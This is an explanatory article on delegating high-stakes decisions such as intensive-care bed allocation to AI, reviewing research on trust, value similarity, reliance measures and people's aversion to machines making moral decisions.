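# Delegating high-stakes decisions to AI, and how trust depends on the AI's similarity to its user

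## What delegation is, and why shared values could matter to it

Delegating a decision means giving another agent the authority to make it, so that the agent's choice takes effect without one's own. People have long delegated to one another, as when a patient under anaesthetic leaves the next step to the surgeon or a company leaves hiring to a manager. They could now also delegate to artificial intelligence (AI), including some decisions about medical treatment, triage, driving and the use of force. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out when people accept this and when they refuse, which they sometimes do even where the AI would do better. Much of this work concerns the hypothesis that people trust an AI more, and delegate more to it, when it shares their values and priorities. Even if they do, that trust may be misplaced, because an AI can share a person's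 priorities and still be poor at the job.

Here, an AI has values only in the sense that, when two goals conflict, its choices favour one over the other with some regularity. Value similarity is the degree to which the AI ranks competing goals as its user does.

Economics gives a reason to expect shared values to matter in delegation. In the principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent with different motives, who may withhold information or pursue other ends. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, hold that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can still lead a system away from what its user wanted. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, cites the economist Dessein's 2002 result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences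 are close enough to the principal's. A large part of the reason for delegating is that the agent often knows more than the principal, but an agent with the wrong priorities will use that knowledge for ends the principal does not want.

### Advice, approval and delegation

A doctor has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, and the hospital's AI can read both patients' records. If the AI recommends a patient and the doctor decides, the AI is a decision aid. If the AI writes the admission order and the doctor signs or rejects it, she is approving a draft. If the AI assigns the bed and the doctor finds out only after the porters have moved the patient, she has delegated the decision.

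Some arrangements fall in between. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that act independently until a human overseer overrides them. If the AI gives the doctor five minutes to object and she spends them resuscitating somebody else, the AI has made the decision, even though she formally had a veto.

A person can also sign off on a decision without really making it. *Behavioural feasible set* uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the AI chooses which facts about the two patients appear on the order and how to describe the trade-off, it may hold the real authority even though the doctor signs. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer's approval counts only if the reviewer has adequate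 information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected 1,000 responses from American online workers about how far they would delegate 100 tasks to AI. The survey offered four options: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI helps, the AI leads and asks for confirmation, or the AI does everything. Respondents most often chose to lead with the AI's help, and the average answer did not favour full automation for any task. They were judging imagined systems, before today's agents built on large language models existed. These agents can send messages, change records and delete files. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) treats any use of such an agent as delegation, which is risky when the operation is hard to undo.

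### High stakes, and the absence of an agreed answer

A decision is high-stakes when a bad outcome would be severe, and more so when nobody can reverse it. Tomašev and colleagues call these properties criticality and reversibility. Deciding who gets the intensive-care bed meets both conditions, because the patient who goes without may die before another bed is free.

They separately list subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than objective fact. Suppose one patient is a woman of 30 who will probably survive on an ordinary ward and the other is a man of 75 who probably will not. How much the bed would improve each patient's chances is a question of fact. Nobody may know the answer that night, but more data or a better model would bring the doctor closer to it. Whether the man's greater need outweighs the many more years the woman stands to lose is a matter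 of preference, so two doctors who agree on every probability could still give the bed to different people.

A decision's stakes are separate from how subjective it is. Choosing a drug dose can be a matter of life and death even though there is a correct answer. Choosing a logo design is a matter of taste and harms nobody. The hard cases for delegation are high-stakes decisions with no agreed answer. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) examines one such case, an AI acting as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, in which people decide what treatment they would want once they can no longer speak for themselves.

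That case also raises the question of whose values should count. According to the paper, human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's preferences under stress or conflict. An AI that faithfully copied such a proxy would override them too. Similarly, an AI that ranks goals exactly as the night doctor does serves the two patients well only if her priorities are the right ones for deciding who gets the bed.

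### Three accounts of trust

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another agent's choices because one expects those choices to be good. This definition follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which adds that the willingness must not depend on being able to monitor or control the other party. Reliance is acting on an AI's output, such as by following its advice or signing an order it wrote. A doctor may trust an AI but never use it, or distrust it but follow its advice because her hospital requires her to.

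Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. An AI may forecast survival well but be useless at talking to families. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable, so it depends partly on shared values. An AI that gave every contested bed to the better-insured patient would be consistent, but a doctor who rejected that rule would not think the AI had integrity. Trust therefore differs from predictability, because the doctor could predict exactly what the AI would do and still not trust it.

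Their model concerns people, and they restrict the definition to parties that seem to act with volition. Some philosophers therefore object that a technological artefact cannot be an object of trust. *Trust in Medical AI*, a 2025 paper on diabetes apps, answers that trust between people and trust in AI are distinct notions that share a core of reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability. For the experiments, the practical question is whether findings about human advisers carry over to machines. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, a 2026 cross-cultural study, still describes this question as underexplored.

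Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted Mayer and colleagues' account of trust to machines. They treat trust as an attitude that links a person's beliefs about a system to the intention to rely on it. It rests on performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work, and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). They match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. Shared values do not fit neatly into this scheme, because Mayer and colleagues associate them with integrity, whereas Lee and See put them under purpose.

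Lee and See also judge whether trust is deserved by comparing it with what the system can do. Trust is well calibrated when the two match. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped. In the case of the intensive-care bed, capability isn't enough to justify trust, because an AI with flawless forecasts may still weigh need against years of life in a way the doctor would never accept.

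The theory of salient value similarity explains trust mainly by shared values. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who seem to hold similar salient values, meaning the values at issue in the situation. On this theory, the night doctor should care how the AI ranks urgency against life expectancy, but not about its other values. The theory concerns social trust, which Siegrist and colleagues define as willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and public health. Social trust in this sense is already close to delegation. They surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values produce trust, and trust raises the perceived benefits of a technology and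 lowers its perceived risks. The model explained the students' answers very well.

A survey of this kind cannot establish causation. Someone who already likes nuclear power may be led by that attitude to trust its managers and credit them with good values. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, include prior attitudes among the rival explanations to value similarity. Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, later concluded that most studies in the field were surveys that revealed little about causality, and called for experiments.

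*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) had already reported one such experiment, in which 152 students in London estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and motorcycling. Each student had two advisers, one from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures varied four times as widely around the true value as the other's, and the students could learn this from feedback over 16 trials. They also read that one adviser had answered five questions about values exactly as they had, and that the other had given the opposite answer to all five. In 16 further trials without feedback, the students favoured the more accurate adviser and also favoured the one who shared their values. The two effects added together, with no sign that either depended on the other.

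The values concerned politics, money, morality, sociability and the environment, none of which bears on how many people die scuba diving. The experimenters had also made accuracy independent of shared values. The students still gave weight to shared values on a question with a right answer, which shows that value similarity can increase trust even when it is no guide to accuracy. The result does not extend to delegating decisions to a machine, because the advisers were human, the contrast in values was as stark as possible, and the students only took advice.

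### Similar in what respect?

An AI can resemble the night doctor in some ways but not others. It resembles her in values if, like her, it ranks urgent need above years of life. It resembles her in decisions if it picks the patient she would have picked, even if its reasons differ. For example, she chooses the man of 75 because he is sicker, while the AI chooses him because he arrived earlier. It resembles her in stated reasons if its on-screen explanation matches hers, though it may cite urgency when it actually chose by arrival time. It resembles her in errors if it goes wrong on the same cases, for instance by underrating the illness of patients who do not complain. She might find an AI with that fault sensible, but it would be of little use as a second opinion.

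An adviser can also resemble its user in appearance or manner. In a study by Twyman and colleagues, students who saw photographs of the advisers put more trust in one of their own sex and age group. Lee and See report that dominant users tend to prefer software that tells them "You should definitely do this", while submissive users prefer milder wording. But similarity doesn't always attract people. In their review, Baines and colleagues find that people also make more use of advice when the adviser has expertise they lack.

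Questionnaires often combine these kinds of similarity. Twyman and colleagues checked perceived value similarity with a six-item scale that covers shared values, goals, views and direction, as well as whether the adviser "acts as I would" and "thinks like me". A high score could reflect any of them.

Measured similarity and perceived similarity can also differ. Alignment to a person is a measure of how closely an AI's decisions match those of one individual. For example, a doctor and an AI decide the same fifty cases, and someone counts how often they agree. Perceived similarity is how similar to herself the doctor believes the AI to be, and she may form that belief without ever seeing the count. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has funded a programme to build alignment to a person into AI for battlefield triage.

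*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) found that how similar people think an AI agent is to them can differ from the similarity measured by a questionnaire. The study used a questionnaire to rank ten values for each of 89 participants, who then consulted five AI agents in a scenario where they had to enter a building to free a hostage. All five agents reported the same traces of gunpowder, but each added advice reflecting a different pair of the participant's values, from the top two to the bottom two. Participants rated the agent with their third- and fourth-ranked values as more like themselves than the agent with their top two. The researchers analysed trust using these ratings instead of the questionnaire rankings. Perceived similarity correlated with trust at 0.46 and accounted for about 31 per cent of the variance in trust.

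The mismatch may come from the wording. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, and a sentence meant to express "security" may not have sounded like it. The correlation may also be inflated, because each person rated an agent's similarity and its trustworthiness one after the other, and a general liking for the agent would raise both ratings. The study links trust to perceived similarity but gives no evidence that a measured match would have the same effect.

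### Accuracy against agreement: an illustration

Invented figures can show when agreement on values is worth having. Suppose the hospital faces 100 bed decisions, of which 80 have a factually right answer and 20 depend on values. AI A is right on 95 per cent of the factual decisions and agrees with the doctor on 50 per cent of the value decisions. For AI B, both figures are 90 per cent. The table shows how often each AI goes wrong by the doctor's standards, and does the same for a hospital where only 5 decisions in 100 depend on values.

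| | Factual mistakes | Disagreements on values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI A, 20 value questions | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| AI B, 20 value questions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| AI A, 5 value questions | 4.75 | 2.5 | 7.25 |
| AI B, 5 value questions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The doctor does better with B, the less accurate system, when there are 20 value questions, but better with A when there are 5. B becomes the better choice when more than about 11 in 100 questions are value questions.

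The sum counts every failure as equally bad. If a factual mistake is more than twice as bad as a disagreement on values, A becomes the better choice even with 20 value questions. The doctor could also make the decisions herself. By definition she never disagrees with herself on values, so if she gets 85 per cent of the factual questions right, she fails 12 times in the case with 20 value questions, which is fewer than A but more than B.

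In practice she would not have these percentages. She would notice a disagreement on values as soon as the AI named a patient, but she might never discover a mistaken forecast, because nobody learns how the other patient would have done with the bed. A doctor who judged by impression could easily prefer B in a hospital where A would serve her better.

### Other reasons to delegate or refuse

Trust is only one influence on whether people hand a decision over. Effort also matters. At four in the morning, the doctor may leave the decision about the bed to the AI because she is exhausted. Lack of time can encourage or discourage delegation. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They also list workload and self-confidence as influences, since a person who feels sure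 of her own judgement has less to gain from anyone else's.

Some people refuse to delegate because they want to keep control, or because the task means something to them. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, a 2026 paper, lists the loss of independence, control and choice among the dangers of delegating to opaque tools. Lubars and Tan give the example of an aspiring writer, who would get little satisfaction from a fully automated text, however good. Cleaning one's house and breaking up with a partner were among the tasks their respondents disagreed on most. Others refuse out of algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgement even when an algorithm performs as well or better.

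Fear of blame can make people more or less willing to delegate. The doctor may let the AI choose so that she isn't responsible for the other patient's death, or she may make the choice herself because she expects to be held responsible even if the AI makes it. If she delegates to escape blame, she may not trust the AI.

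## How trust and willingness to delegate are measured

A doctor may delegate a decision to an AI to avoid blame, without trusting the AI, so experiments need to measure trust and delegation separately. Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, but they can observe reliance and delegation directly. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, researchers can't tell whether an AI's advice deserved to be trusted or followed just from knowing that someone trusted the AI or took its advice.

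### Questionnaires and repeated ratings

The most widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, originated in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which was work for the US Air Force. Participants use a system, or read about one, and then rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Some statements express trust ("I am confident in the system") and others distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one score.

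McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on modern AI in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* by giving participants descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car and a medical diagnosis app. One study varied how well the system performed and another varied its integrity, with 270 people in each. Scores were much higher for the better system in both. The researchers also cut the scale down to three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust, for experiments that measure trust repeatedly. None of the three mentions integrity, but scores on the short version were also lower for an AI that lacked it. A low score on the short version therefore doesn't show whether a participant doubts the AI's competence or objects to its principles.

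The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates these reasons. In the first version, from *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), participants rate how well each of 16 words or short phrases describes an agent, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a second version with 20 items in five groups of four. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) prints the full list, which includes "predictable" (reliability), "skilled" (competence), "principled" (ethics), "candid" (transparency) and "considerate" (benevolence). Each group has its own average. Reliability and competence make up performance trust, and the other three make up moral trust.

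Participants can also tick "Does Not Fit" for any item, and researchers then leave it out of the average. A machine's moral trust score therefore comes only from the words that participants thought could apply to a machine. Participants don't always distinguish between the five groups of items. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between the groups are often above 0.5 and that analyses usually find only two underlying factors. They also describe an experiment in which news of an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores, so participants can distinguish between the groups when they have a reason to.

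The published accounts of how both questionnaires were developed are incomplete. In the HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), expert reviewers found that the paper on the second version met 3 of their 13 guidelines, though much of the missing information is in Ullman's dissertation. According to the database's entry on the older scale, its developers tested single words but published full statements, and it is unclear whether they tested those statements. Work by McGrath and colleagues partly fills that gap.

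Neither questionnaire has an item on whether the agent shares the participant's values. A questionnaire at the end of an experiment also doesn't show how trust changed during it, so some researchers have participants move a slider or pick a number after every decision. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each layperson 30 science questions and each medical doctor 30 diagnosis problems. On each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them, a rating that didn't cover the AI's values. Because each rating came before the next problem, the researchers could check whether it predicted what the participant did on that problem.

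### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. The participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. The score is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covered:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a general practitioner thinks that 10 in 100 patients with certain symptoms have bowel cancer. An algorithm estimates 30, and she revises her estimate to 25. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the algorithm's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A score of 0 means she ignored the algorithm, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

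The ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. If the doctor had started at 29 and ended at 31, she would have scored 2 for a trivial change. If she had started at 30, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers usually drop the undefined cases, set scores above 1 to 1 and set negative scores to 0. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that this clipping can distort the average.

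*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. With neutral advisers, people moved further on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones. Moving half-way is often sensible, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy, but people typically move less than that.

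An average weight of advice can also be far from most individual responses. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), 157 British general practitioners estimated the cancer risk of 20 invented patients before and after seeing the figure from a real risk calculator. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, or about halfway from the doctors' first estimates to the calculator's figure, but only 12 per cent of the scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The doctors ignored the calculator in 29 per cent of responses and adopted its figure outright in 27 per cent.

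### Agreeing and switching

Weight of advice doesn't work for the intensive-care bed, because a doctor can't choose an option half-way between two patients. For choices like this, researchers can count how often the participant's final answer matches the AI's. That agreement rate includes cases where the two would have agreed anyway. If the doctor and the AI independently pick the same patient in 80 cases out of 100, and she switches to the AI's choice in 5 of the other 20, their agreement rate is 85 per cent. Her switch rate, the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer, is only 25 per cent.

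When a question has a right answer, Srinivasan and Thomason divide the disagreements further. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the participant switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the participant rejects. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Rosbach and colleagues measured something similar with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's help. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct first judgement.

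Over-reliance and under-reliance can't be defined when there is no agreed right answer. If a doctor switches to the patient the AI recommended, she may have deferred too readily, or the AI may have reminded her of something she cares about. The switch rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures only advice-taking, not willingness to delegate, because the doctor still makes the final choice.

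### Choosing an agent, or none

A forced choice comes closer to delegation. The participant sees how two agents handled some cases and must choose which should handle the next one. The medics in the later section on battlefield triage made this kind of choice.

Researchers often report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even chance has odds of 1. An odds ratio divides the odds under one condition by the odds under another, so a value of 1 means no difference. If similarity has an odds ratio of 2, it doubles the odds of choosing an agent. The resulting change in the chance depends on what the chance was to begin with.

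| Chance without similarity | Odds | Doubled odds | Chance with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% |

A forced choice shows which agent people prefer, but not whether they want to delegate. Suppose 70 of 100 doctors choose AI A over AI B when they must pick one. When they can also keep the decision themselves, 60 do so, 28 choose A and 12 choose B. A still gets 70 per cent of the delegated decisions, but only 40 of the 100 doctors delegate. The later section on sharing the user's decision or reasons gives opt-out rates by role.

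Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, used a game that let participants opt out. Participants saw a trivia question and the opening words of a language model's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the model or say they would look the answer up later. Relying on the model earned points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored zero. Relying on the model was close to delegating, because participants accepted an answer they hadn't seen. However, the points did not affect their pay, so a bad choice had no consequences outside the game.

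Experimenters can use payments to make participants lose money when they choose badly. Srinivasan and Thomason paid a flat fee of $1 or $2 plus $0.10 for each correct final decision, but their participants made those final decisions themselves. To attach money to delegation itself, an experimenter has to let the agent's choice determine somebody's payment and give the participant no chance to revise it. The payment can reward a correct answer to a factual question, but a moral question has no agreed answer, so the decision itself has to be about money, such as how to split £10 between the participant and a stranger. Even then, such small sums poorly represent the stakes of a decision on which a patient's life depends.

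### Producing and recording similarity

The simplest way to make an AI seem similar to a participant is to describe it that way. For example, a participant tells the experimenter that she puts urgent need first, then reads that the AI does too. Such descriptions take little effort to write and are easy to vary, but they test her reaction to a claim about the AI rather than to its behavior. She may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

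Researchers can also build the agent from the participant's own answers. The participant decides a set of cases or fills in a questionnaire, then receives one agent that matches her answers and one that doesn't. The like-minded adviser in the experiment by Twyman and colleagues was a simple version. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) goes further by letting people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and value-based reasoning match theirs in different ways.

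An agent built to match a cautious doctor will also be cautious, and she may like it more for its caution than for its similarity to her. The experimenter can check by showing the same agent to a bolder doctor, who will also like it if the appeal is caution but not if the appeal is similarity.

Some researchers give everyone the same AI, without manipulating its similarity to the user, and count how often each person agrees with it. This shows what people do with a real system, but those who often agree with it may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, experienced doctors might agree with a good AI more often and also be more used to working with software, so agreement would correlate with trust even if similarity had no effect. Other researchers ask participants how similar to themselves the AI seems.

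Studies that vary similarity through descriptions or tailor-made agents can support a causal claim because the experimenter can decide at random who meets a similar agent. Randomization balances the groups on experience, mood and attitudes to computers, apart from chance differences. Studies that rely on natural agreement or ratings of similarity lack this randomization, so researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

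Another problem with similarity ratings is that perceived similarity may result from trust. Suppose the night doctor comes to trust the AI after seeing it make three good forecasts. If she is later asked whether it shares her priorities, she says yes, because she thinks well of it and has seen nothing to the contrary. Her two ratings would correlate even though trust came first. The correlation that Mehrotra and colleagues found between perceived similarity and trust would look the same whichever one influenced the other.

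A good impression of one trait can improve people's impression of another. Zhou and colleagues compared two agents that were identical except that one opened half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, the greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by about 33 per cent and of its competence by about 8 per cent, although a greeting is no evidence of competence. A good record could raise perceived similarity in the same way. An experimenter could test this directly by varying the AI's accuracy at random, keeping its values fixed and asking participants how similar it was to them.

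Even randomly assigning the agent doesn't fully establish that perceived similarity raises trust. If people who meet a matching AI report both more similarity and more trust, the match caused both, but it may have raised trust first, and the trust may then have raised the similarity ratings. For instance, people may trust a matching AI because its choices look competent to anyone who would have made the same ones.

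### Hiding the machine

People may react to whether an agent is a machine as well as to what it decides. In a blinded experiment, participants don't know which agents are AI, or that any of them are. The experimenter might present every agent as an unnamed decision-maker and show only its choices. Any preference must then come from the choices, so blinding is a good way to isolate the effect of similar decisions.

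Blinding also removes the effect of any dislike of machines, which matters a great deal in real delegation. A doctor might prefer the decision-maker that ranks patients as she does, but a blinded result can't predict whether she would still let it allocate a bed after learning that it is software.

The reverse design keeps the advice the same and changes only the label, so any gap in weight of advice comes from the label. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph and received advice supposedly from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5000 other people. But "trained on 5000 images" suggests experience as well as a machine, and results collected by Bailey and colleagues show that hints of quality alone can change how much weight people give to advice. Varying both the label and the decisions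 in one experiment would show whether similarity affects trust as much when people know the adviser is a machine as when they think it is human.

### How closely stated trust and behaviour agree

Studies of this question mostly report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At 1, two measures rise together in a perfect straight line. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendation, which accounts for 18 per cent of the variation. But the paper also reports negative correlations between stated reliance and agreement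 with the AI in each of three conditions, from −0.17 to −0.35, so it is weak support for any link.

Srinivasan and Thomason found much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and the switch rate. They grouped the decisions by the participant's latest trust rating and calculated one switch rate for each level of trust, which averages out the differences between individuals. If people switched 30 per cent of the time at a trust rating of 3 and 80 per cent at a rating of 8, the averages could lie close to a straight line, even though one in five decisions at the higher rating went against the AI. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.96 that Zhou and colleagues report between changes in perceived competence and changes in reliance, because they also calculated it over groups of users.

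Trust questionnaires predict stated intentions well. In the two larger studies by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in whether people said they would use the system. But participants reported both their trust and their intentions after only reading about the system, and the researchers call for tests against actual behaviour.

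When researchers measure behaviour as well as trust, behaviour sometimes changes less. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and found that when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently fall by as much. In one study, the AI made deliberate errors, and participants lowered their trust ratings more than they reduced their use of its advice. In another, describing a situation as risky affected stated trust more than reliance. This evidence is limited, because the review covers only six studies and several never measured behaviour after an error.

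Different measures can rank the same partners differently. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared robot and human partners in an online task, with about 33 participants for each. People relied on the robot in 28 per cent of cases and on the human in 22 per cent, and the robot also scored higher on the multidimensional trust questionnaire. But trust ratings given during the task were higher for the human (3.66 against 3.30). These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, so they could be due to chance.

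Trust and reliance differed most in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which interviewed students. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, citing their experience and reliability, but relied more on AI. The paper attributes this to social barriers that make people harder to approach for help. Counting only whom the students consulted would have wrongly suggested that they trusted AI more.

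## Experiments in which people refuse to let machines make moral decisions

The students who consulted AI more often than their teachers, despite trusting it less, only wanted help and could ignore its advice. People are more reluctant when a machine makes a final decision about somebody's life. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies of this reluctance with online workers in the United States and Canada. They defined aversion as finding moral decisions less acceptable when made by a machine than by an adult human.

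### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In the first study, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Some then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new model of car, and others that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it was appropriate for this driver or program to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding. The researchers reversed the ratings of the last statement and combined all three into a permissibility score.

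Later studies used the same three statements. In the parole study, either a supercomputer called CompNet or a state committee decides whether to release prisoners. In the medical scenario, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military scenario, either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile at a terrorist hiding in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

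| Decision | Outcome given to participants | Human's score | Machine's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery | Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Surgery | Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Missile strike | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

These gaps are large compared with how much individual ratings varied. Divided by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, they ranged from 0.62 for the successful surgery to 1.61 for parole. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. But participants didn't always approve of the human. After the failed surgery and the failed strike, Dr Jones and Colonel Jones both scored below 3, the midpoint of the scale.

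The parole gap may partly reflect the committee's described expertise. Participants read that the committee included legal and mental health experts and community representatives, but about CompNet they read only that government agencies used it for calculations, estimates and decision-making. Someone could prefer that committee to CompNet without objecting to machines in general.

People might also object to machines making these decisions because they expect machines to decide badly. To address this, Bigman and Gray had the human and the machine in the medical and military scenarios make the same decision with the same result. In one study, 485 people read about either the failed strike or a successful one, which killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. Success raised the scores of both Colonel Jones and CompNet, but the gap between them did not change significantly.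 In the medical studies, the machine that cured Jason scored slightly lower than the doctor whose operation killed him (2.71 against 2.81), although those scores come from separate groups who read slightly different descriptions.

Holding the outcome fixed doesn't completely rule out doubts about competence, because participants rated whether the machine should make such decisions, not only whether it had made this one well. They could have attributed Jason's recovery to luck and expected HealthComp to do worse with the next child.

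Another possibility is that people dislike being subject to a machine's decision even when it goes well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that writers on statistical prediction have discussed since at least 1979 the idea that algorithms are dehumanising, but notes that most such explanations rested on anecdote. This objection would persist after a good outcome, as the preference for Dr Jones did. But permissibility scores can't show whether participants found HealthComp dehumanising, because none of the three statements mentions how a machine's decision treats the patient. A later section covers patients' related fear that a machine will treat them as average.

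### The explanation that machines cannot think or feel

Bigman and Gray argue that people object to machines making moral decisions because they expect a moral decision-maker to have a complete mind. In their account, the mind consists of agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. In the parole study, participants rated the committee higher than CompNet on agency (3.88 against 2.73 out of 5) and much higher on experience (3.70 against 1.20).

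The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which checks how far a difference shrinks when a statistical model includes its suspected cause. In the parole study, adding the ratings of agency and experience reduced the effect of having a machine decide by 60 per cent. In both surgery studies and the study of the failed strike, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. Experience mattered more than agency for the failed strike, but only agency made a reliable contribution when Jason recovered.

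Some descriptions made the machine's lack of feeling explicit. In the study where Jason dies, participants read that HealthComp was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while Dr Jones had a great capacity for it. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the study of the failed strike with 243 people, leaving out such remarks. The gap remained, at 2.77 for Colonel Jones and 1.65 for CompNet.

A mediation analysis can't establish that people are averse to machines making moral decisions because they think machines lack minds. Somebody who hates the idea of a machine choosing whether to operate on a child may rate its capacity to think lower for that reason. Almost everyone rated the machines near the bottom of the scale for experience, the capacity to feel, so the analysis can barely separate the effect of lacking feelings from the effect of being a machine.

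Bigman and Gray came closer to a causal test by changing how much feeling HealthComp seemed to have. They played 240 people a recording of either a flat computer voice saying it had no emotions or an expressive voice saying it did. The expressive voice raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but ratings of permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that an apparently emotional machine unnerved people, cancelling out any benefit. The test was also weak, because even the expressive voice left most participants unconvinced that HealthComp could feel much.

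### What an advisory role and greater expertise changed

People accepted the machine far more readily when a human made the final decision. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people saw some value in the machine's judgement but did not want it to replace the doctor's.

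Expertise had a large effect in one test and none in another. In the first, 201 people chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp after reading how often each one's decisions turned out well. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent chose HealthComp. When HealthComp succeeded 95 per cent of the time and Dr Jones 75 per cent, 72 per cent chose HealthComp and 28 per cent chose Dr Jones, whose decisions went wrong five times as often.

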